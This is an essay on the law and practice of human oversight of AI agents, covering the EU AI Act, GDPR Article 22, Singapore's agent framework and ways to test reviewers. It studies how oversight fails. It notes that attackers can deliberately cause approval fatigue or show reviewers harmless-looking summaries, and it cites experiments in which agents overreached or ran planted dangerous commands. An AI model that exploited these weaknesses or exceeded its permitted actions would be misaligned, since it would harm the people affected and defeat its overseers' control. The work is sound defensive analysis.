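| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | She can invite an applicant whom the agent ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Stopping it doesn't leave half of the rejections sent |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it doesn't specify how many errors the overseer must catch. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak safeguard. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants left most silent defects unresolved despite a warning about the limits of the supplied checks.

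For software that identifies people at a distance, for example from camera images, the article requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and must tell applicants that it is using one to help make decisions about them.

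A personnel manager who notices a bad ranking but needs a director's permission to change it would probably lack the necessary authority. Even with full authority, the manager would probably lack the necessary support if they had to check 400 applications in one morning.

### When an office agent is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and some ways of managing workers. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics or behaviour.

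In May 2026 the European Commission gave draft examples that show where the line runs in an office:

| Task | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Rank or score applicants | High-risk, even if recruiters can override the ranking |
| Run background checks that give applicants a risk score | High-risk, because the system profiles them |
| Put information from CVs into a searchable database | Exempt |
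| Schedule interviews and send reminders | Exempt |
| Send an email confirming that an application has arrived | Exempt |
| Allocate work to a law firm's associates by their past behaviour, including how quickly they answer email | High-risk |
| Track parcels and tell an employee about a possible labelling mistake | Not a listed use |

By these examples, the mailbox agent can confirm that an application has arrived and forward it to the personnel department. If it also picked out the five most promising applicants, the company would be using it for a high-risk purpose. Assigning messages to staff according to how quickly each person usually replies could also be a high-risk use.

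Adding an approval gate doesn't change whether a system is classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that human involvement can't change a system's purpose and can only help to show that its task is procedural or preparatory. The guidelines also treat linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A company therefore can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by having one agent extract details from CVs, another summarise them and a third put the summaries in order.

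A general office assistant is harder to classify because its classification depends partly on how the provider describes its purpose. According to the European Commission, a system counts as high-risk if the provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the assistant sifting CVs. If the provider does consistently exclude recruitment and a company uses the assistant for it anyway, the company may take on the provider's duties as well as its own.

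The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines were still a draft in September 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

### Why the duties don't apply yet

The oversight duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to a timeline last updated in October 2026 in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

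One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Commission requested them from two European standards bodies in 2023, but those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The law presumes that a provider that follows a published standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Until a standard covers oversight, providers have to work out for themselves what "effectively" means in Article 14. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* on that article, but following it doesn't bring the same presumption.

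### Decisions made without a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Article 22 could therefore cover an agent that rejects a job applicant, but it is very unlikely to cover one that confirms a change of address.

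The article allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. When a decision relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Token human approval doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2018 guidelines that a decision still counts as solely automated if a manager routinely applies the software's results without any real influence on them. They added that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice similarly held that a company's automatically generated credit score can itself be an automated decision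 if a lender draws strongly on it to decide whether to grant a loan.

Suppose the agent drafts 200 rejections and the personnel manager approves them in ten minutes. She spends an average of three seconds on each, too little to consider an application. The rejections would probably count as solely automated decisions, even though the log contains 200 approvals in her name. If she instead read each application, knew the requirements of the job and could invite somebody the agent had rejected, she would be making the decisions, even if she agreed with the agent most of the time.

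Genuine human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it doesn't stop an AI system that ranks applicants from being high-risk under the AI Act.

### Guidance written for agents

Neither law contains approval rules made specifically for agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, has published a governance framework for them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that it asks organisations to define points that require human approval, and names four triggers. In the mailbox, these could be:

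- a high-stakes decision, such as changing a bank account number
- an irreversible action, such as sending a reply
- unusual behaviour, such as 200 address changes on a day when the agent would normally make 20
- a limit set by the user, such as sending all messages from one customer's lawyer to the shift lead

The example protocol has no gate for unusual behaviour. Such a gate could catch a mass mistake made up of actions that each look routine, but only after the company has recorded enough ordinary days to know what is normal.

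Bengio and colleagues also drew up the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities. The last of the ten principles in its companion report on agents concerns human oversight. It starts from the position that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, so organisations should require human decisions at set points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Between those points, organisations can monitor the agent, review actions in batches or use AI to help with oversight. Developers should build in ways for the agent to pause and ask, and deployers should choose the combination of methods. Whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents should keep oversight coherent across all of them.

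An organisation can relax its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, though the principle doesn't specify how much evidence that takes. The principle concerns the agent's performance, not the reviewers'. Before letting the agent act alone, a company that found its reviewers approving everything would still have to show that the agent rarely makes the mistakes they were missing.

Bengio and colleagues describe security as another reason to limit approval requests. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause approval fatigue on purpose, or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries. For example, a stranger could send the mailbox 50 messages that each lead to a trivial request, followed by one that asks for a new bank account number.

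In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also consulted companies on agent security. According to Bengio and colleagues, Microsoft replied that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, while Anthropic and Perplexity identified approval fatigue as a core weakness. These are the views of companies that sell agents, not NIST's position. The joint guidance from the six cyber security agencies, which advises limiting agents to low-risk tasks, isn't binding either.

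| Text | Status in late 2026 | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Adopted; duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies now | Yes, for solely automated decisions with significant effects |
| Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems | Draft in September, with a final version planned by the end of the year | No |
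| Singapore's framework for agents | Published | No |
| Singapore Consensus, Principle 10 | Published in July | No |
| NIST's risk framework | Published | No |
| Joint guidance from six cyber security agencies | Published | No |

Ignoring the agencies' advice can still have legal consequences. The GDPR requires appropriate security for personal data, so a company that gave its agent access to every mailbox despite that advice could find it harder to defend its choice after a leak.

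### Should the law require approval?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared 41 government policies with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight functions these policies assign to them. He also argues that the policies do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and to shift responsibility from the institution to the employee overseeing them.

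Much of the research behind this conclusion concerns people who receive a prediction or recommendation, such as a risk score for a defendant. Stopping an agent from deleting a database is a different task. In the experiments on agents, the share people stopped ranged from 14% of the planted dangerous commands in Anthropic's study to 60% of the overreach in Yan's. These results support Green's point that a law shouldn't assume oversight works, but not the broader claim that it never does.

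Anthropic likewise opposes rules that prescribe approval of every action. Its *Trustworthy agents* describes letting users approve a whole plan instead, because users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but independent studies also found approval fatigue. Article 14 is compatible with Anthropic's position because it requires effective oversight without prescribing approval of each action.

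There is also a good case for mandatory approval, because it identifies a person who answers for the action. A rejected job applicant can ask the manager who approved the decision to explain it, and the manager can't reply that the system did it. If the manager also has to record a reason, the applicant has something specific to contest. Approval before the decision can prevent harm that an appeal may not repair, for example if somebody else has the job by the time she wins. An inspector can also check fairly easily whether a required approval took place, while whether oversight was "effective" is more open to argument.

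But a person can be named as responsible by her signature without having any real control. Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system she could hardly influence. Jarmak proposes holding people responsible only where they have control. By that standard, the personnel director who gave one manager ten minutes to check 200 rejections is at least as responsible as the manager.

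Reviewing decisions one at a time also can't reveal some of the harm that the AI Act is meant to prevent. Suppose the agent rejects 60% of male and 75% of female applicants with similar qualifications. Each rejection may look reasonable to the manager, because the difference appears only when somebody compares the two groups' rejection rates.

The disagreement is partly about what approval is for. If the aim is to catch mistakes, the law should require approval only where reviewers do catch them. If the aim is to make somebody answerable for a serious decision about a person, approval can be justified even when it rarely changes the result, provided the reviewer has time to decide. This favours mandatory approval for a few consequential decisions, such as rejecting an applicant, but not for routine actions such as archiving a message.

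### What a regulator could ask for instead

Green proposes moving the burden of proof to government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification and approve or reject it.

The AI Act requires some documentation of human oversight, but less evidence that the oversight works. Under Article 27, certain deployers must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, and describe their oversight measures. That description could be accurate even if the measures don't work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is inviting comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. The template would be a natural place to request results from tests of the oversight measures.

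For the recruitment agent, a regulator could ask for several kinds of evidence:

- **Control:** the manager rejects a test action in front of an inspector, who checks that it doesn't run.
- **Detection:** the employer plants wrong rankings during ordinary work and reports how many the reviewers catch.
- **Time:** the employer compares the number of decisions with the hours its staff spent on them.
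- **Fairness:** the employer compares results between groups of applicants.
- **Appeals:** the employer reports how many applicants contested a decision, how many succeeded and how long it took.

The easiest test is to compare the time that proper checks would take with the time staff recorded. If an employer rejects 6,000 applicants a year and a proper check takes three minutes, its staff need 300 hours. If they recorded only 40 hours, they spent an average of 24 seconds on each application, so most applicants can't have received a proper check. But enough recorded hours wouldn't prove that staff paid attention, so the regulator would still need the test with planted errors.

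Measuring how reliably reviewers catch errors is harder for a small employer. If its reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted errors, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 61% to 92%. The provider could combine results from many customers to learn whether its review screen helps people find mistakes, but each employer would still have to prove from its own records that it gives staff enough time.

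A regulator would also have to decide what an employer must do if reviewers miss most planted errors. The employer should first have to stop using the agent's rankings, and resume only once it has improved the review or shown that another control catches the same errors. Simply dropping the approval step would remove a weak safeguard without replacing it.
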